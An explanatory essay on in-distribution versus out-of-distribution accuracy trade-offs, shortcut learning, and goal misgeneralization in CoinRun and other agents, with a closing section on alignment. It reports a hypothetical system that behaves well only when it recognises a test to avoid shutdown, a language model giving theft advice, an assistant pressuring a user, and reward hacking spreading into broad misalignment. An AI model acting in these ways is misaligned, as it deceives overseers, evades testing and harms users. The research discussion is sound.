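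Developers usually have labeled ID data, so the easiest strategy is to choose the model with the highest ID accuracy. Two large studies seemed to support this. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues rescaled ID and OOD accuracy and found that the two followed a nearly straight line across models. They suggested that developers could therefore focus on a single metric.

In *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a variety of pretrained networks on many datasets and found more varied results. OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy on only some datasets. On others, models with similar ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, every model did badly OOD, or there was no clear pattern. But they never found a trade-off in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, and they advised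 practitioners who want robust models to focus on ID accuracy.

### When ID and OOD accuracy conflict

Such a trade-off is easy to construct. Suppose the shape rule identifies birds correctly in 90% of photos everywhere, while the sky rule is right in 95% of training photos but only 20% of later ones. Switching from shape to sky gains 5 points of ID accuracy and loses 70 points of OOD accuracy. If a model uses the sky rule on a random fraction p of photos and the shape rule on the rest, its accuracies in percent are:

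ID = 90 + 5p

OOD = 90 − 70p

Across models with different values of p, each additional point of in-distribution (ID) accuracy comes with a 14-point drop in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. This is misspecification, and choosing the model with the best ID validation score would favor the sky rule, just as training does.

Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, a 2023 conference paper. They started with ten networks that the creators of Camelyon17 had trained from different random seeds. For each network, they retrained the final layer with ten new seeds and recorded the result after each of ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They then repeated this with their gradient diversity penalty, training 24 classifiers at a time, which produced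 another 24,000.

They plotted each of the ten networks separately. Among the ordinary classifiers, OOD accuracy tended to fall slightly as ID accuracy rose over the epochs. The diverse classifiers covered a wider range and clearly showed the falling trend in several plots, often next to a rising one. This suggests that improving ID accuracy helps OOD accuracy up to a point and then harms it. Some plots were hard to read because even the diverse classifiers left large gaps.

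Teney and colleagues then showed how earlier studies could have missed the pattern. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The falling trends disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. The networks differed in overall OOD accuracy, which hid the trend within each one, and fixing the number of epochs removed most of the variation in ID accuracy.

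Selecting models by ID accuracy can hide the trade-off in the same way. For example, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) tuned every method on their *Spawrious* benchmark for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods had reached 98–99% ID accuracy, which left almost no variation for detecting a correlation.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, without using the diversity penalty. The evidence varies in strength:

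- **Scientific abstracts from different periods:** There was a clear trade-off across training epochs, random seeds and methods.
- **Waterbirds:** The trade-off was also clear, but this is a synthetic dataset whose creators reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test set.
- **Online comments:** The trade-off was pronounced when the researchers fine-tuned a whole language model and minimal when they trained only a linear classifier.
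- **Yearbook portraits:** The correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- **Hospital readmissions:** This was the exception, with a mostly positive correlation.

They also proved that the trade-off can arise in linear regression. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the target everywhere. Each of the others equals the target plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between ID and OOD data. Adding one of these unstable features always reduces the ID error, and it also increases the OOD error if the noise changes by more than a certain threshold. The proof does not show that changes this large are common.

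Teney and colleagues accept that it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. The trade-off also applies only to a particular architecture and training method. Other researchers have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in the Camelyon17 experiment by adding knowledge about the task. For a new dataset, Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures of performance instead of assuming that ID accuracy is a reliable guide.

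### Later tests of accuracy on the line

Researchers have since disputed what a positive correlation means. One interpretation is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks don't test for them. They derived the conditions under which a distribution shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses or becomes much weaker out of distribution. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks "misspecified",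 whereas Teney uses the word for the training objective.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger of shortcut learning with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients. If the test images also show chest tubes, the benchmark will not reveal the problem.

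Averaging over a test set can also hide harmful shifts within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. They then searched for subsets of these examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models left out of the search.

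ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across the full set of 71,433 chest X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In the PACS dataset, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the negative correlation did not come simply from selecting the hardest examples.

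This supports Teney's warning about relying on a single average, but it does not show how often whole test sets have an inverse correlation, because the search was designed to find one. On Camelyon17, Salaudeen and colleagues found a positive correlation over the full test set across many architectures. Their finding is compatible with Teney's results, where the inverse trend appeared among classifiers that shared a pretrained network.

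Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which connect images with text, without training them on these datasets. Correlations were positive even on the selected subsets, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not interpret this as robustness, because both the ID and OOD examples might have been new to these models, or both might have been in their training data.

### Learning which algorithm suits which shift

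If no training algorithm works best for every shift, a developer needs a way to choose one. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, tried to learn this choice from experience. Their selector chooses among five algorithms before the developer trains any models on the new dataset:

- ERM;
- GroupDRO, which focuses training on the groups with the highest error;
- oversampling small groups;
- undersampling large groups;
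- logits adjustment, which encourages a wider margin between classes for small groups.

Jiang and Teney resampled existing datasets to create hundreds of small tasks with different types and degrees of shift. They ran all five algorithms on each task and measured the error on the worst group, where a group is a combination of a class and another attribute, such as birds without blue sky. They then trained a small neural network to predict which algorithms would do well from a short description of the training data, including its size, the imbalance between groups and how easily a model could use the shortcut.

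On new tasks made from photos of celebrities, the algorithms chosen by the learned selector had an average worst-group error of 47.7%. Always using ERM gave 57.8%, and always using undersampling, the best fixed choice, gave 49.8%. A perfect selector would have achieved 44.9%, so the learned selector closed a little under half the gap between undersampling and perfect selection. It also beat every fixed choice on tasks from a different collection of photos, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

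A simple decision tree did almost as well and produced readable rules. It favored ERM or oversampling for mild shifts, undersampling for severe shifts with enough data, and logits adjustment for severe shifts with little data.

The selector mainly relies on labels for the attribute that might act as a shortcut, but Jiang and Teney found that it still worked with estimated descriptions when these labels were missing. Their method for measuring shifts handles only two classes and two attribute values. They also expect the selector to work only on shifts similar to those in its training tasks.

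## What the findings imply for AI alignment

Teney's papers present his work as research on reliable generalization and sometimes fairness. *Predicting is not Understanding*, for example, describes underspecification as a warning that deployed models may behave unexpectedly. Alignment researchers also ask whether an AI system pursues the goals its designers intended. Even where *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* calls a task "misaligned" with a transformer, the term means that the architecture's inductive bias doesn't suit the task. Any implications for alignment are therefore inferences from his findings, not views to attribute to him.

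Alignment researchers have already drawn part of the connection. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, relate their results to Geirhos's work on shortcuts and D'Amour's on underspecification. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, cite Teney's diverse training as a forerunner of their method.

### The coin and the end of the level

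In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in all 100,000 training levels it lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

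"Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earn the same reward on every training level, just as the shape rule and the sky rule give the same answer on every training photo. The levels varied a great deal in layout, which helped the agents learn to play, but the coin was always at the end, so training didn't distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made failures much rarer. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent could learn to seek the coin anywhere after training with coins only in the last fifth of each level. A little variation in the coin's position was enough, but the researchers already knew that this was what they needed to vary.

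"Reach the end of the level" was only one interpretation of what the agents had learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall permeable to see whether an agent would stop there, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 trials. Yet the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on its estimates. Two components of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

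Some of their other results resemble the findings on images. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide even when the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around it, until that region became quite large. Shah's 2020 experiments with a noisy simple feature had a similar result.

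An agent might learn a substitute goal for reasons other than simplicity. Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents made detours to collect them all before opening the last chests, although they needed only half. One suggested explanation is that agents come across keys more often than they earn rewards. This has no close equivalent in image classifiers, because they receive a label for every example.

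### What counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which an agent stops doing anything sensible. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights η(R). The second is the corresponding average for fixed patterns of behavior d, which need not serve any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher than the second on average. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old location was goal-directed, and 0.067 for a path from an agent that mostly wandered at random. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge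 that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more loosely, so that it covers any learning system. They say a system has a goal if its behavior amounts to performing some task well, even if it doesn't represent that goal internally. The system must also be able to perform the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after light retraining. They apply this definition to image classifiers that detected snow instead of wolves, or rulers instead of skin tumors. A bird classifier that detects sky instead would also qualify if it could easily learn to recognize birds. However, the word "goal" adds little when a system only outputs labels, and Langosco and colleagues say that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning.

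### When the reward is wrong

The CoinRun reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this kind of failure from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want, and notes that both can happen at once. One way to tell them apart is to check how much reward the agent earns after conditions change. An agent that exploits a faulty reward still scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on its training reward.

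Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" fit the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice. If so, the model learned what the feedback rewarded, and the feedback itself was flawed.

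Teney's term "misspecification" also covers cases where the training signal is accurate but a shortcut earns a better score. In a version of CoinRun where obstacles sometimes hid the coin but the end of the level was always easy to find, an agent that ran to the end could collect more coins in training than one that searched for them. Choosing the agent with the highest training reward would then favor the wrong goal, much as choosing by ID accuracy did for some of the tissue classifiers.

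Teney's findings may apply most directly to reward models. Developers often train a model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward for a language model. The reward model learns from labeled examples, as an image classifier does. If the preferred answers in its training data are both accurate and confident, it could learn a shortcut and score confidence instead of accuracy. It would then reward the language model for confident answers, even when they are wrong.

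### Where the analogy weakens

An agent's actions change what it encounters, whereas a bird classifier has no effect on the next photo. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, creating a situation they had rarely seen in training, and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. A developer can't fully specify the test distribution in advance if it depends on what the agent does.

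The agent's remaining skills can also make a failure worse. In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did much worse than an agent acting at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that techniques that normally improve generalization may therefore be useless or harmful. If an agent plans with a biased model of reward, for instance, a more accurate model of its environment helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. A component's better OOD performance does not show that the whole system is safer.

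OOD tests also assume that the system does not change its behavior because it is being tested. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intended, while the other pursues a different goal but has learned that bad behavior could get it shut down. A new test would not distinguish them if the second system recognized it as a test. Teney's experiments on image classifiers include no such case. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal computation, but note that a deceptive model might learn to defeat that check too.

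### Learning several goals and choosing one

Several goals can fit the same training data, so a developer could try to learn more than one and decide between them later. Shah, Varma and colleagues propose keeping all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to a person when the functions' outputs differ. Retraining with different random seeds would rarely produce such differences, because Langosco's agents misgeneralized consistently across seeds.

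Armstrong and colleagues tried to learn two different goals with an algorithm called ACE. It learned from ordinary levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information. It used the images to form two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person could compare an image of success under each hypothesis and pick the intended one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version involved no human choice and maximized the average of the two hypothesized rewards.

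| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a human choice | 71.70% |

The simple program is an important comparison because an agent can pick up many coins by accident on its way to the end. The standard agent barely beat this program, and Armstrong and colleagues saw the agent jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

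This is encouraging evidence for diversification outside image classification. The method also replaces oracle selection with a step a developer could carry out, since the person needed only to look at two pictures. But the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the standard agent, ACE also had access to the new levels, as D-BAT does to unlabeled images, so some of the gain may come from extra practice there. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check. CoinRun also has two obvious candidate goals, including the intended one, whereas in a more complicated task the intended goal might not be among the hypotheses.

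Idiap's *UNDERSPEC-ROBUSTNESS* project (2023 to 2026) proposes a similar procedure for models that combine images and language. It aims to find several predictive features in the data, generate ambiguous examples where those features conflict, and ask people for the right answer. For the bird classifier, one such example could be a picture of a bird indoors. Idiap calls the intended result "human-aligned" models, by which it means models that meet human specifications of fairness and robustness.

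### Do language models already have the missing information?

Shah, Varma and colleagues also list changing a model's inductive bias as a possible remedy. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that small design changes affect what language models learn easily. They trained more than 6,000 small transformers, replacing the usual activation functions with two learned curves of 64 points each. Tuning the curves to each of seven datasets of text, code and mathematics improved learning on that dataset. Curves tuned on English text also worked for code and did about as well as standard functions on mathematics, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than standard functions on text and code.

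The curves worked very poorly when the researchers tuned them on tokens in scrambled order, so the benefit did not come from word frequencies alone. These experiments measured prediction and the accuracy of answers in models of 40 to 120 million parameters. They did not test which of two goals a model would pursue, so using architecture to favor an intended goal remains speculative.

A reasonable objection to the analogy is that language models learn from more than ambiguous examples. Their training text covers coins, walls and what people want from games, and a developer can tell them to "collect the coin". Teney's argument about underspecification allows for this, because he claims only that additional information is necessary. Broad pretraining and written instructions both provide such information, and the CoinRun agents had neither.

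However, a model can have the information it needs and still not act on it. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. The written instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Its behavior fit the rule "ask at least one question first", which was consistent with all ten examples. The experiment shows that examples can fit a rule that conflicts with the instructions, but it is poor evidence that current models, which are far more capable than Gopher, would make this mistake.

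Their hypothetical scheduling assistant raises a harder problem. It learns to book restaurants for a user who always met friends there before the pandemic. It later knows that she prefers video calls but still tries to persuade her to eat out. More knowledge about people would not correct this behavior, because the assistant already knows what she wants. Pretraining makes it more likely that a model can represent the intended goal, but further training still has to make the model pursue it.

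The examples chosen for this further training matter because many narrow rules can fit a set of similar examples, while fewer can fit a varied set. Narrow examples can also teach a broad rule. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported in *School of Reward Hacks* that training language models to exploit flawed scoring on harmless tasks led to misaligned behavior more widely. Examples of cheating on small tasks fit both "cheat on tasks like these" and "behave badly in general". Which rule a model learns may depend on which is easier to reach from its pretraining, and that could be the broader one. If so, simplicity bias would sometimes spread a fault beyond the training examples.
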